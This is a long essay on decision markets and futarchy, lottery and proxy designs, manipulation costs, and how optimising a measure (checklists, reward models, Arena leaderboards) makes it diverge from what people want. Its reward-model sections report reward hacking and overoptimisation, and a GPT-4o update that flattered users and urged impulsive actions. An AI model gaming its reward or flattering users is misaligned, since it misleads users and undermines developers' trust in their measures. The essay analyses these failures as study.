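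Forecasters who make a forecast worse also owe the multiplied amount. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) avoids this with contracts that traders pay for in advance. If the car park has a 5% chance of being built, a contract on whether half the residents would use it pays $20 if the town builds it and they do. If the town builds something else, the buyer loses her money. A trader who thinks there is a 70% chance that half the residents would use the car park if it were built can buy ten contracts at 60 cents each for $6. She expects to receive 0.05 × 0.7 × $200, or $7, which gives her the same expected profit of $1 as an ordinary market. She can lose at most $6, but the sponsor's possible loss now has no limit known in advance, because traders may buy any number of contracts. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take over the risk.

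### Risking 160 times the prize

Another design uses market prices only as advice and lets bets stand only when a lottery makes the decision. Suppose officials must choose between two firms for a building contract. They toss a coin 1% of the time, and bets on the winning firm then stand. The other 99% of the time they cancel all bets and make the choice themselves, hiring the firm with the higher market price in four out of five of those cases.

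The critique that introduced the Bronze Bull points out that this invites a rich but inferior firm to buy its own contracts and hold up their price. The firm gets the work 0.99 × 0.8, or 79%, of the time through its high price. It loses its stake only when the coin toss picks it, which happens 0.5% of the time. If the work is worth B to the firm and it stakes L, its expected gain is

0.792 × B − 0.005 × L

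This stays positive until L reaches about 158 times B, which the critique rounds to 160. An honest trader who wanted to correct the price would have to tie up a similar sum for a 0.5% chance of any profit, and could earn more from government bonds.

The figure is a break-even point that ignores the firm's cost of tying up money. At 4% a year, setting aside 158 times the value of the work for two months would cost slightly more than the work is worth. Smaller stakes could still be profitable, and a stake of ten times the value of the work might be enough to discourage everyone else.

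One reply is to sell lottery collateral, claims that pay $1 only if the coin toss goes a particular way. A claim with a 0.5% chance of paying should cost about half a cent, so a trader could back $100,000 of bets for $500. If she buys contracts worth 70 cents for 60 cents, her $500 has an expected value of about $583. The return is the same as in an ordinary market, because she no longer ties up money she will almost certainly get back. This closely resembles the contracts and insurers that Wang and Pfeiffer propose.

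The dishonest firm can buy the same claims, but it loses its advantage over honest traders. It can afford to waste at most 0.79 times B up front, and anyone who bets against it earns a full return. An insurer would have little reason to fear better-informed customers, because no customer can predict a fair coin toss. The insurer would still need enough reserves to pay when the rare case occurs, or enough separate markets to spread the risk.

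If bets stand only after a lottery, officials can regularly act on a price without destroying its causal meaning, contrary to another of the critique's claims. The lottery is independent of the state of the economy and of what the traders know, and what officials do in the other 99% of cases can't change the value of a bet that they cancel in those cases. The exception is a policy whose effect depends on why officials adopted it, such as a reform that people trust less once they learn that it was chosen by lottery.

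### Deciding without a lottery

Three other designs let a town always build the plan with the best forecast. The simplest pays one adviser a share of the result, say $10 for each point of average satisfaction with whatever the town builds. Her best strategy is to recommend the plan she expects residents to like most. But this design uses only one person's knowledge, and how to pay several advisers who disagree is still an open problem.

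*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes asking forecasters to predict something that will be known whatever the decision is. The town might commission a private survey about each plan and pay people for predicting the results, so that their payments don't depend on what the town builds. Wang and Pfeiffer tested a version of this with simulated agents, whose private signals about two options were each right two thirds of the time. After about five million rounds of learning, the decisions were as good as those of a statistical model that saw every signal. Nobody can expect human traders to practise for that long. The method also requires independent signals and no collusion, and it gives forecasters no reason to reveal facts that the survey can't pick up, such as the engineer's knowledge that the site floods.

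Uncertainty about which options will be chosen can sometimes replace the lottery. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) considers a lender who asks a community which borrowers will repay, and names construction projects as another case where deciding at random is hard to accept. The lender always picks the borrowers with the best forecasts, but people don't yet know who those will be when they report, which gives them a strict incentive to be honest. This might work for a city with many similar sites, but it would help less in a town where everybody already knows which of three plans is ahead.

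### Votes and reward models

Unlike traders in a conditional market, voters have no refunds on cancelled bets to exploit. They can still mistake a correlation for an effect, for example by voting for a pool because towns with pools seem happier.

A reward model can make the same mistake. If users rate long answers higher, that may be because a chatbot writes them mostly for questions it can answer well. Making every answer longer would then help nobody. Developers can address this more easily than a council can, because they can randomly assign different answers to the same question thousands of times a day. Random assignment removes the confounding in which answers people see, but it can't show which feature of an answer made them prefer it.

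### Measuring the bias

The coin markets show that the bias exists, and the theorems show how to remove it. Its size in practice is still unknown, but a city with many small projects could measure it. The city would announce that a lottery will settle one project in ten, then open two decision markets for each project, both comparing the same two plans. Bets on a plan would stand in the ordinary market whenever the city builds that plan, but in the lottery market only if the lottery chose it. Traders in the lottery market would pay in advance and receive scaled payments. If the gap between the plans is wider in the ordinary market than in the lottery market, the difference is an estimate of the bias.

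This comparison needs no survey results, so it is much cheaper than a trial of markets against votes. If the difference typically varies by half a point of satisfaction between projects, about 30 projects would be enough to detect an average bias of a quarter of a point. The projects that the lottery settles would also gradually show whether the lottery's prices were accurate.

The city should also vary two conditions at random. It would decide half the projects as soon as trading closes and the other half after waiting two weeks while news comes in. The contracts would pay according to the whole district's prosperity on some projects and satisfaction with the building on others. If Hanson is right, the bias should nearly vanish on the projects the city decides at once. If the Bronze Bull is a real danger, the bias should persist even on those projects, and should be larger when the contracts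 depend on prosperity.

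## What happens when the target is pushed to its maximum

In *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI* (April 2015), the blogger Jeff Kaufman describes someone who writes down a measure that seems to match human values and sets a powerful optimiser to work on it. The easiest ways to raise the measure may be the ones that make it diverge from those values. Many people who feared this from AI also favoured futarchy, which likewise involves writing down values and handing them to a process that is indifferent to them. Kaufman asked why one would be very dangerous and the other very good.

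Kaufman's example was GDP, which counts only market work. If two parents each look after their own children, that work adds nothing to GDP. If they pay each other $20,000 a year to swap, GDP rises by $40,000 and the children get no more care than before. Kaufman thinks GDP per person is one of the best measures of how a country is doing, but he expects that pushing hard to raise it would turn many small daily tasks into paid work.

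Readers of *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI* replied that voters can keep revising futarchy's measure, whereas nobody may be able to correct a superintelligent AI once it is running. They also said that futarchy works at human speed, has fewer ways to act on the world, and produces decisions that people can ignore if they are ridiculous enough.

These replies work well against a sudden, obvious failure, such as a law that makes everyone take a pleasure drug, but less well against slow drift. Suppose each of twenty policies adds 1% to GDP and takes away one hour a week of people's unpaid time with their families. Each may look like a fair trade, but together they raise GDP by 22% and take away 20 hours a week. Voters could still change the measure, but by then many firms would depend on the old one and lobby to keep it.

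Ignoring ridiculous decisions has a drawback too. One reader, who had written about confounding in prediction markets, objected that prices lose their causal meaning if traders expect people to override the market. Whether they do depends on why people override it. Suppose the pool's design is equally likely to be good, with a satisfaction score of 8, or bad, with a score of 4, and councillors will cancel three quarters of the bad designs. Pool contracts are then worth 7.2, not 6. If the library would score 6.5, the market favours the pool, which is the right choice because the town gets the library anyway if the councillors cancel. But if councillors cancel pools whenever money is short, the price includes the benefits of a healthy budget and the objection holds.

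### A measure that is right 99% of the time

Suppose the town has decided to build a pool and invites architects to submit designs. A consultant scores each design on a checklist, and the council builds the one with the highest score. For 99 designs in 100, the score equals the satisfaction residents would report, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. The other 1 in 100 meets every item on the checklist in a useless way, such as with a huge pool too shallow for swimming. It scores 12, but residents would give it 0.

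With n designs, the chance that none is useless is 0.99ⁿ, and the best of n ordinary designs has an average satisfaction of 10n/(n + 1). The town's expected satisfaction is the product of the two.

| Designs submitted | Average score of the winner | Average satisfaction with the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 12.0 | 0.1 |

Comparing more designs makes residents happier, up to about ten. Beyond that, the score keeps rising but satisfaction falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. The checklist is as accurate as before on a typical design, and a council that checked 50 random designs would have a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong with the checklist. But choosing the highest-scoring design out of hundreds nearly always selects one of the rare designs that the checklist scores wrongly.

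### The curves for reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same pattern in reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They couldn't ask people to judge every answer, so a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human annotators. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimised a chatbot against those, and tracked the gold score as the chatbot drifted from its starting point. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the gain in gold score after reinforcement learning follows

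gain = d × (α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain disappears completely when d is e times as large, or when the divergence is about 7.4 times its best value. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, for instance, the gain is 1.00 at d = 1, peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4.

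Leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The formula fitted well, though a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Correcting for answer length, an obvious thing for a chatbot to exploit, did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the decline can begin before training has gone through the data once, and that it also appears when developers simply generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one.

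More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far developers should let a chatbot drift when they have M comparisons. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given question. Whatever method developers use, the average gain over the starting model is at most

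σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the limit on divergence. The two terms inside the minimum have separate proofs. A policy that stays within K of a starting model that knows nothing about quality can gain at most σ√(2K). And M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above the average.

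If every answer is relevant, 3,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 4.2σ and 300,000 allow up to 5.2σ, so a hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by less than a quarter. Aouad and colleagues advise letting the drift, K, grow in line with the logarithm of pM, because allowing less drift wastes data and allowing more risks overoptimisation. They tested this rule on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

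Their ceiling is flat beyond the best K, and they construct a case in which extra drift does no harm. Whether overoptimisation occurs therefore depends on the errors in the particular reward model. In the pool example, there would be no problem without the useless designs. The main weakness of all these experiments is that the gold standard is another model. They show how one model's scores diverge from another's, but people's approval may start to fall earlier or later than the gold model's score.

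### A chatbot that flattered its users

The problem affected real users when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

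OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

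A made-up example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Training favours the answer with the higher total, so the chatbot's behaviour can change sharply once the weight on users' ratings passes one third.

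OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none of the tests before launch measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers despite the testers' doubts. Those numbers came partly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback as the new training signal, so if flattery won approval in training, it would also win approval in the trial.

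OpenAI already had a written rule against flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec has a whole section on the subject. So publishing principles that people can read and criticise does not ensure that training follows them.

OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

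This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and no public data separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The company had also changed the mixture of signals, so the case doesn't show how much optimisation it took for approval and benefit to diverge. Still, it supports part of the reply to Kaufman, since people noticed the failure and reversed it within days. They could do so because flattery is easy to see and OpenAI had kept the old model.

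### Votes as a target for an industry

Arena's public leaderboard began as a way to measure chatbots, but companies came to compete for the top spot. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better one. Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and scales them so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A 100-point lead therefore means winning 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead means winning 51%.

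The gaps at the top of chatbot rankings are small. According to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1526 points in the week to 15 November 2026. Its four-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon was well within the margin of error, and it would win only about 54% of votes against the chatbot in tenth place. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research at MIT and IBM in which deleting 2 of 57,477 votes changed which chatbot came first. When two chatbots are nearly equal, swapping their ranks does users little harm, but it can matter a great deal to a company that advertises being first.

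In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million votes on 243 chatbots and found that Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores overstates quality, much as the council's search did. Singh and colleagues showed how noisy the scores can be by submitting the same chatbot twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other chatbots in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

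They also simulated the advantage, but reported it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena replied that the size of the effect depends on a spread of scores that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. Arena calculated that the best of 50 equally good versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain fades as new votes come in. It added that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, that its testing policy has been public since March 2024, and that any company may submit as many versions as Arena has room for.

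The figures for noise are easier to reconcile than the dispute over them suggests. If all the versions are equally good, picking the one with the highest score produces an expected gain of about 1.5 standard errors for 10 versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. A chatbot's score has a standard error of about 5 points after a few thousand votes, so the expected gain for 50 versions is about 11 points, which matches Arena's figure. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, and so a standard error of about 10. With a standard error that large, the best of 27 versions would gain about 20 points from luck alone.

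Luck also matters less when the versions resemble each other. In examples from *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026), 27 related versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. On another leaderboard, which uses fixed test questions, Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 claims that one model beats the next lacked statistical support, even before allowing for private testing.

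New votes remove the part of a lead that comes from luck, but not the part a company gains by learning what wins votes. Meta later acknowledged entering a Llama 4 chatbot tuned for the leaderboard, and the ordinary version did significantly worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena's data in the training mix from zero to 70%, the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, while Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between its results and the leaderboard's.

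Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena's business depends on trust in its scores. Arena has agreed that if a company tested more than ten versions at once, it will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. The programmer Simon Willison thought Arena's first response missed the main point, which is that letting companies hide their losing versions encourages them to optimize for the score. Publishing every version's score, as Singh and colleagues recommend, would address that directly.

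### The price and the measure

Anyone who spots an error in a decision market's price can profit by correcting it, so defenders of these markets can argue that a price is harder to corrupt than a reward model or a leaderboard. At least in a busy market, this is a good reason to trust the price as a forecast of the welfare measure, but it doesn't protect the measure itself. A trader earns nothing by proving that the measure has stopped tracking welfare, and she loses money if she bets on welfare while the contract pays on the measure.

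If all 100 residents answered the survey in case X, average satisfaction would be 6.0 with the pool and 9.4 with the library. Suppose the firm that wants to build the pool can keep 37 of the 40 people who dislike it from replying, perhaps by offering the survey only at the pool. The pool's average among the other 63 is 9.5. Traders who expect this will bid the pool's price above the library's, and the town will build the pool. The market will have forecast the survey result correctly, but a less accurate market might have served the residents better.

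Officials whose budgets or reputations depend on the result can also influence it by rewording a question, moving the survey to a sunny week or changing what counts as a reply. The town could protect itself by choosing a measure that is harder to fake, such as income or lifespan, but such measures leave out much of what people want from a pool. Measuring more of what they want usually requires surveys and judgements, which are easier to influence.

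### Sabotage and extinction

Traders can also profit by changing the outcome. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the new pool has to close within a year, and it trades at 1 cent. Someone who buys $1,000 of these contracts and then wrecks the pumps collects $100,000. If they instead spend the $1,000 on the opposite contract and guard the pumps, they make about $10. It is usually easier to wreck something than to build it, and markets also reward causing rare events far more than preventing them.

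Few small markets would have $1,000 of contracts for sale at 1 cent. With the automated market maker described earlier and *b* set at 100, buying raises the price, which limits the saboteur's profit to 100 × ln 100, or about $460, unless other traders join in. The guard can make about $1. A large national market would offer much bigger profits.

An exchange could even out the returns by changing how much money each side must deposit. At a price of 1 cent, buyers of the unlikely contract might deposit 99 cents, then receive $1.98 if the pool closes and 98 cents if it doesn't, so wrecking the pool would only double their money. But the 98 cents comes back either way, so a lender could safely advance it, which would restore the old return. The rule would also discourage honest traders who foresee a disaster that everyone else has missed.

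Extinction creates a different problem, because nobody can collect on a bet once everyone is dead. Suppose a policy has a 20% chance of killing everyone and otherwise brings welfare of 10, while a safe alternative brings 9. If extinction counts as zero, the risky policy has an expected welfare of 8. But traders will pay up to 10 for its contracts, because they lose money only if they die and have no use for it, so the market selects the risky policy.

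A milder version of this problem affects any disaster that changes what money is worth. If an event has a 10% chance and would halve the value of a dollar, traders will pay only about 5 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens. The exchange can correct for this if it knows how much value money would lose, but no correction works when the value falls to zero. Voters don't face this difficulty, because someone who fears extinction can vote against the risky policy without depending on a payout afterwards.

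### Paying traders on people's later judgement

One reply to Kaufman proposed a fix that combines the methods. Whoever proposed a goal would decide, after the deadline, whether the policy had met it, and futarchy would pay traders according to that decision instead of an objective statistic such as GDP. The proposer could then refuse to count a policy that had met the goal only on paper.

In the town, a proposer who holds contracts could vote for the result that earns him a profit, so a jury would be safer. Two years after the pool opens, twenty residents chosen by lot would visit it, hear from people who use it and people who don't, and rate from 0 to 10 how well it has served the town. Contracts would pay according to the jury's average rating, so the market would forecast what residents will think on reflection.

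Many of the tricks in this section would then no longer be profitable. Jurors can mark down a pool too shallow for swimming, ask why 37 residents never answered a survey, and ignore income that comes from parents swapping children. The same approach lets traders bet on extinction. A panel could publish its estimate of the risk a year after the decision, and contracts could pay out on that estimate while the traders are alive to collect. Because the judgement comes after the decision and changes only the payout, it also avoids the objection that overrides distort which bets stand.

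A jury has the same problems as voting. Someone has to decide who may serve and how to combine the verdicts. If jurors only name the plan they would have preferred, the forty people's larger stakes in case X again go uncounted. If jurors rate the plans instead, they can exaggerate, and their ratings are hard to compare, as with any other score. Jurors must not own contracts, and the town has to keep their names from anyone who does.

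It also brings in the problems of labelling, because the optimisation target is now the jury's approval. Careful jurors with two years of evidence should be harder to flatter than someone pressing a thumbs-up button, but they will still miss things. In the checklist example, suppose a jury would give 0 to nine in ten useless designs but be fooled into giving the rest a top rating. Traders who forecast the jury correctly would give the designs that fool it the highest price.

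| Designs submitted | Satisfaction, checklist | Satisfaction, jury |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 3.7 |

The best number of designs to search rises from about 10 to about 30. Beyond that, satisfaction falls just as it did with the checklist. The less often the judges are fooled, the more designs the town can search before this happens.

Juries are expensive, so some designers would like to settle markets without them by paying early traders according to the prices that later traders set. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, conclude that such a market rewards honest trading only if all traders start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since. Otherwise a trader does best by guessing what later traders will believe. People who disagree about values or how the world works will rarely meet that condition,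 so somebody outside the market has to judge. The town could save money by randomly choosing one project in ten for a jury to judge and paying ten times the usual amount on it, as in the lottery designs described earlier.

Developers could aim a reward model at the same target by training it to predict what users will think of an answer after a month instead of what they click right away. This is close to OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction. A market would then differ from a reward model mainly in who makes the forecast and what they stand to lose if they are wrong.

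### Which target fails first

On present evidence, learned scores degrade soonest. Several groups have plotted how answer quality rises and then falls as a system is optimized against a reward model, and a developer can score thousands of answers in minutes at almost no cost. Leaderboards come next, though the evidence is a few documented cases rather than a curve. Each new version needs thousands of human votes, which slows the search for versions that score well. A national welfare measure would probably last longest, because it would face perhaps a few dozen serious proposals a year.

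That order mostly reflects how fast people can search, and is weak evidence about which measure is best. GDP might fail sooner than a reward model if both were optimised equally hard, and nobody has plotted a comparable curve for a measure that markets optimise.

The missing comparison would apply the same optimization pressure to all three methods. Researchers could take 50 questions with 100 answers each and pick the best of 1, 10 and 100 answers to each question, separately by a reward model's score, crowd votes and market forecasts of a jury's verdict. A separate panel, with plenty of time and access to evidence, would then rate the 450 winning answers in place of the gold model. The panel would cost relatively little, but pricing every answer would take 5,000 markets, and finding enough traders for them would be hard.

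## How much each person counts, and who can gain more influence

In an election, each of the town's 100 residents starts with a hundredth of the influence. A market gives no weight to residents who don't bet and most of the weight to those who bet heavily. If the council trains a model on residents' comparisons, someone who compares 300 pairs of plans counts about three times as much as someone who compares 100. To gain more influence, traders can put up more money, voters can recruit or pay other voters, and labellers can compare more pairs or give false answers.

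### Money and prices

A trader's influence on a price depends on how much money he has and how much of it he will risk. A retired engineer with $100,000 in savings who stakes $50 has less influence than a gambler who stakes his last $500.

On Polymarket, a few accounts do most of the betting. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) counted 39,820 accounts, or wallets, that had bet on congressional races by 10 August 2026. The top 1% accounted for 68% of the money traded, down from 83% in 2024, and the bottom half for 0.2%. Ten wallets accounted for 17% and together had bet on 426 of the 470 races. One person can own several wallets, so the true concentration may be higher.

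Winnings were even more concentrated. Nearly 82,000 accounts bet on the midterms, and more than half lost money, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. The Straits Times reports that 819 accounts, the top 1%, took 91% of about $23 million in winnings, and that 82 accounts took more than half. The other 99% lost a combined $15 million.

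Luck alone could produce these figures, so they don't prove that a skilled few beat everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people bet against each other on coin tosses. Ten of them stake $10,000 each, the other 990 stake $10 each, and half of each group wins. The ten most successful accounts then take 91% of the winnings, and the other 99% of accounts lose about $50,000 between them.

To identify skilled traders, researchers have to check whether the same accounts keep winning. Gomez-Cram's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* describes a study that did this with 1.7 million accounts and $13.7 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. About 3% of accounts made consistent profits, and their trades predicted later prices and final results. The majority of accounts generated most of the trading but did not make prices more accurate. ForkLog's *Researchers Question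 the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that the skilled accounts and professional market makers together took more than 30% of all profits, which leaves up to 70% for accounts with no record of lasting skill. Frequent trading is not a sign of skill. Among Polymarket users who made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks, Pew Research Center found that 33% lost more than $1,000 and 27% gained a similar amount.

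Defenders of markets can accept all of this. Elisabeth Diana, a spokesperson for Kalshi, told CBS News that traders who get better at forecasting can earn more and that their trades make the market more efficient. A council that wants to know how satisfied residents would be with a pool has no reason to give a wild guess the same weight as an informed one.

However, somebody has to pay the skilled traders, and at present the less skilled ones do. New York City residents lost $17.6 million on Kalshi between 1 January and 11 August 2026, according to figures from the city council. Traders that Kalshi classes as institutional won $210 million over the same period, though Diana says many of them are individuals. A town could sponsor an automated market maker, which would spread the cost of the forecast over all taxpayers instead of relying on residents who overrate themselves.

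Another defence is that wealth gives traders more influence over the market's predictions, but not over the values used to judge the outcome. A rich trader who dislikes swimming can't make the pool less satisfying by betting against it, and he can expect to lose money if he bets against what he believes. If the contracts pay on a survey that every resident answers, each person's satisfaction makes up a hundredth of the average, however much they can afford to bet.

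This defence fails when an organisation judges proposals by an asset price. The price of a token or a house depends on what people can pay, so wealth affects the measure as well as the forecast. The problem is worse if token-holders also vote on the measure. Suppose one investor owns 510,000 of a DAO's million tokens and 500 members own 980 each. The investor can choose the measure alone and may prefer a quick rise in the token price to low fees for users. The market could then forecast the measure perfectly even though the other members had no influence over what it was.

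### Equal ballots

An election gives equal weight only to people who are allowed to vote and who turn out. If 35 of the sixty pool supporters and 38 of the forty library supporters turn out, the library wins by three votes, although most residents prefer the pool. The vote also leaves out swimmers in the next village and the children who would use the pool. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that representatives may have to stand in for small children and animals when developers align an AI system, and a council could appoint representatives for children as well. A welfare measure can include outsiders, as Hanson's weights for foreigners and likely migrants do, but only if the people who choose the measure agree.

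Equal ballots can still produce very unequal results. Suppose the town votes on ten sites and splits 60 to 40 each time. If everyone is equally likely to be in the majority on each site, the average resident gets the plan they want on six. If the same sixty always vote together, they win all ten and the other forty win none. Under quadratic voting, if each resident had 100 credits for the ten votes and the sixty spread theirs evenly, the forty could win four sites by spending all their credits on those.

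A resident can gain more influence in an ordinary election only by persuading people, helping them get to the polls or bribing them. A secret ballot makes bribery a poor investment, because the buyer can't check how anyone voted.

Many DAOs give one vote for each token instead, so anyone can buy votes openly. Suppose a DAO has a million tokens worth $5 each and $2.3 million in its treasury, and the holders of only 100,000 tokens usually vote. Someone could buy 100,001 tokens for about $500,000 and pass a proposal that pays her the whole treasury. She would gain $1.8 million even if her tokens became worthless. In practice, her buying would push up the price, and other holders might vote to stop her if they noticed in time.

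### Who teaches the model

To influence a reward model, a labeller only has to be hired, and doesn't need anyone's vote or much money. Conitzer and colleagues report that researchers have recruited labellers through freelance and crowd-work services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, through contractors such as Scale AI, and on specially built websites. People who sign up for this work may differ from a chatbot's users in age, income, country and politics.

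Conitzer and colleagues list unrepresentative data as a known problem with RLHF, and say that poor modelling of human diversity may lead to political bias. Outsiders can find a political slant in a chatbot's answers, but without the preference data they can't easily tell whether it comes from the labellers, their instructions or the text the model was first trained on.

A developer who knows who the labellers are can correct some of the imbalance by weighting their comparisons, but this can't help a group that has no labellers. Suppose swimmers make up 60% of the town's residents but 80 of its 100 labellers. Giving each swimmer's comparisons a weight of 0.75 and everyone else's a weight of 2 restores the right proportions, though the sample is then only about as reliable as a representative sample of 80 people.

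People who make more comparisons also have more influence. If each of the forty compares the pool with the library more than one and a half times as often as each of the sixty, most of the recorded choices favour the library. A company that pays by the comparison therefore gives extra weight to the fastest workers, unless it limits how many comparisons each person can submit.

The company also decides which answers people compare and what question it asks about them. A reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons ranked harmful answers very differently from one trained on its harmlessness comparisons, so the person who writes the instructions may have more influence than any labeller.

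### What it costs to push a price

With the automated market maker described earlier, it is possible to calculate what it costs to push a price away from the truth. If an event has probability p and a trader moves its price to p′, her expected loss is

b × [p ln(p/p′) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′))]

With *b* at 100 and a true probability of 50%, moving the price from 50 to 55 cents costs a manipulator about 50 cents on average. Moving it to 60 cents costs $2, and moving it to 90 cents costs $51. Small moves therefore cost very little if nobody responds. But a trader who moves the price back can expect to gain exactly what the manipulator expects to lose, and the manipulator then has to pay again to move it.

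Some economists have thought manipulation of prediction markets fairly harmless. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) summarises an argument by Hanson and Ryan Oprea that a manipulator makes informed trading more profitable and can even make prices more accurate. The argument depends on informed traders noticing the manipulation and having enough money to reverse it.

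Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested whether traders reverse such pushes. In each of 817 markets on Manifold, they chose at random whether to bet "yes", bet "no" or do nothing. Each bet was sized to move the price by five percentage points. Other traders undid part of the change, most quickly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A follow-up using a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

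Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the pushes lasted partly because some traders took the false price as information. Markets with more traders, more activity or a matching market on another platform were harder to manipulate. A town's market would probably have few traders and no matching market elsewhere. A five-point push is too small to make a bad plan look good, but it could change which of two plans with similar prices is chosen.

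Some real-money markets are also easy to move. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that 87% of markets had less than $10,000 of trading in August 2026. In 69% of those for which it had current offers, a $100 bet would have moved the price by at least five cents.

### When managers suspect manipulation

A manipulator can harm a decision even without moving the price, if the people who use the market stop trusting it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, studied this with students at the University of Exeter. Each of their 196 markets had eight traders and four managers. One of three states of the world was true. Half the traders learned that one state was false, and the other half learned that another was false, so together they had enough information to identify the true one.

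After watching two minutes of trading, the managers voted on a policy. The right policy earned each of them 400 units, a wrong one cost them 400, and keeping the status quo earned them 100. In some rounds, two of the traders would earn 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half the sessions, everyone knew whether these manipulators were present. In the other half, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance they were present.

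| Manipulators | What managers knew | True state had the highest price | Votes that followed the highest price | Managers' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | That they were absent | 93% | 89% | 312 |
| Absent | That there was a 50% chance | 95% | 76% | 237 |
| Present | That they were present | 75% | 59% | Below 100 |
| Present | That there was a 50% chance | 68% | 58% | Below 100 |

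The second row shows the effect of suspicion alone. Prices were as informative as before, but managers earned 37% less than the 374 units they would have earned on average by always following prices. When manipulators were present, managers did worse than if they had ignored the market and kept the status quo, because they often voted against the highest price when it was right.

Following the highest price every time would have earned more than the status quo, even with manipulators present. That supports Hanson's plan to let prices decide automatically, which would stop officials from ignoring a good price out of mistrust. A large gap between prices was also a useful sign. When the highest price was at least four times the second highest, it was right in 25 of 28 markets with manipulators. But only two of the eight traders in this experiment were manipulators, and they had no more money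 than the others, whereas a property developer who wants a council contract could outspend everyone else in the market.

### Changing the number that pays

Manipulators can also change the outcome that determines a contract's payout. Dai and colleagues studied a Polymarket contract that paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin rose over a five-minute window. After the contract launched in February 2026, net orders on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. Part of the resulting price change reversed within ten seconds, which suggests the orders did not reflect new information.

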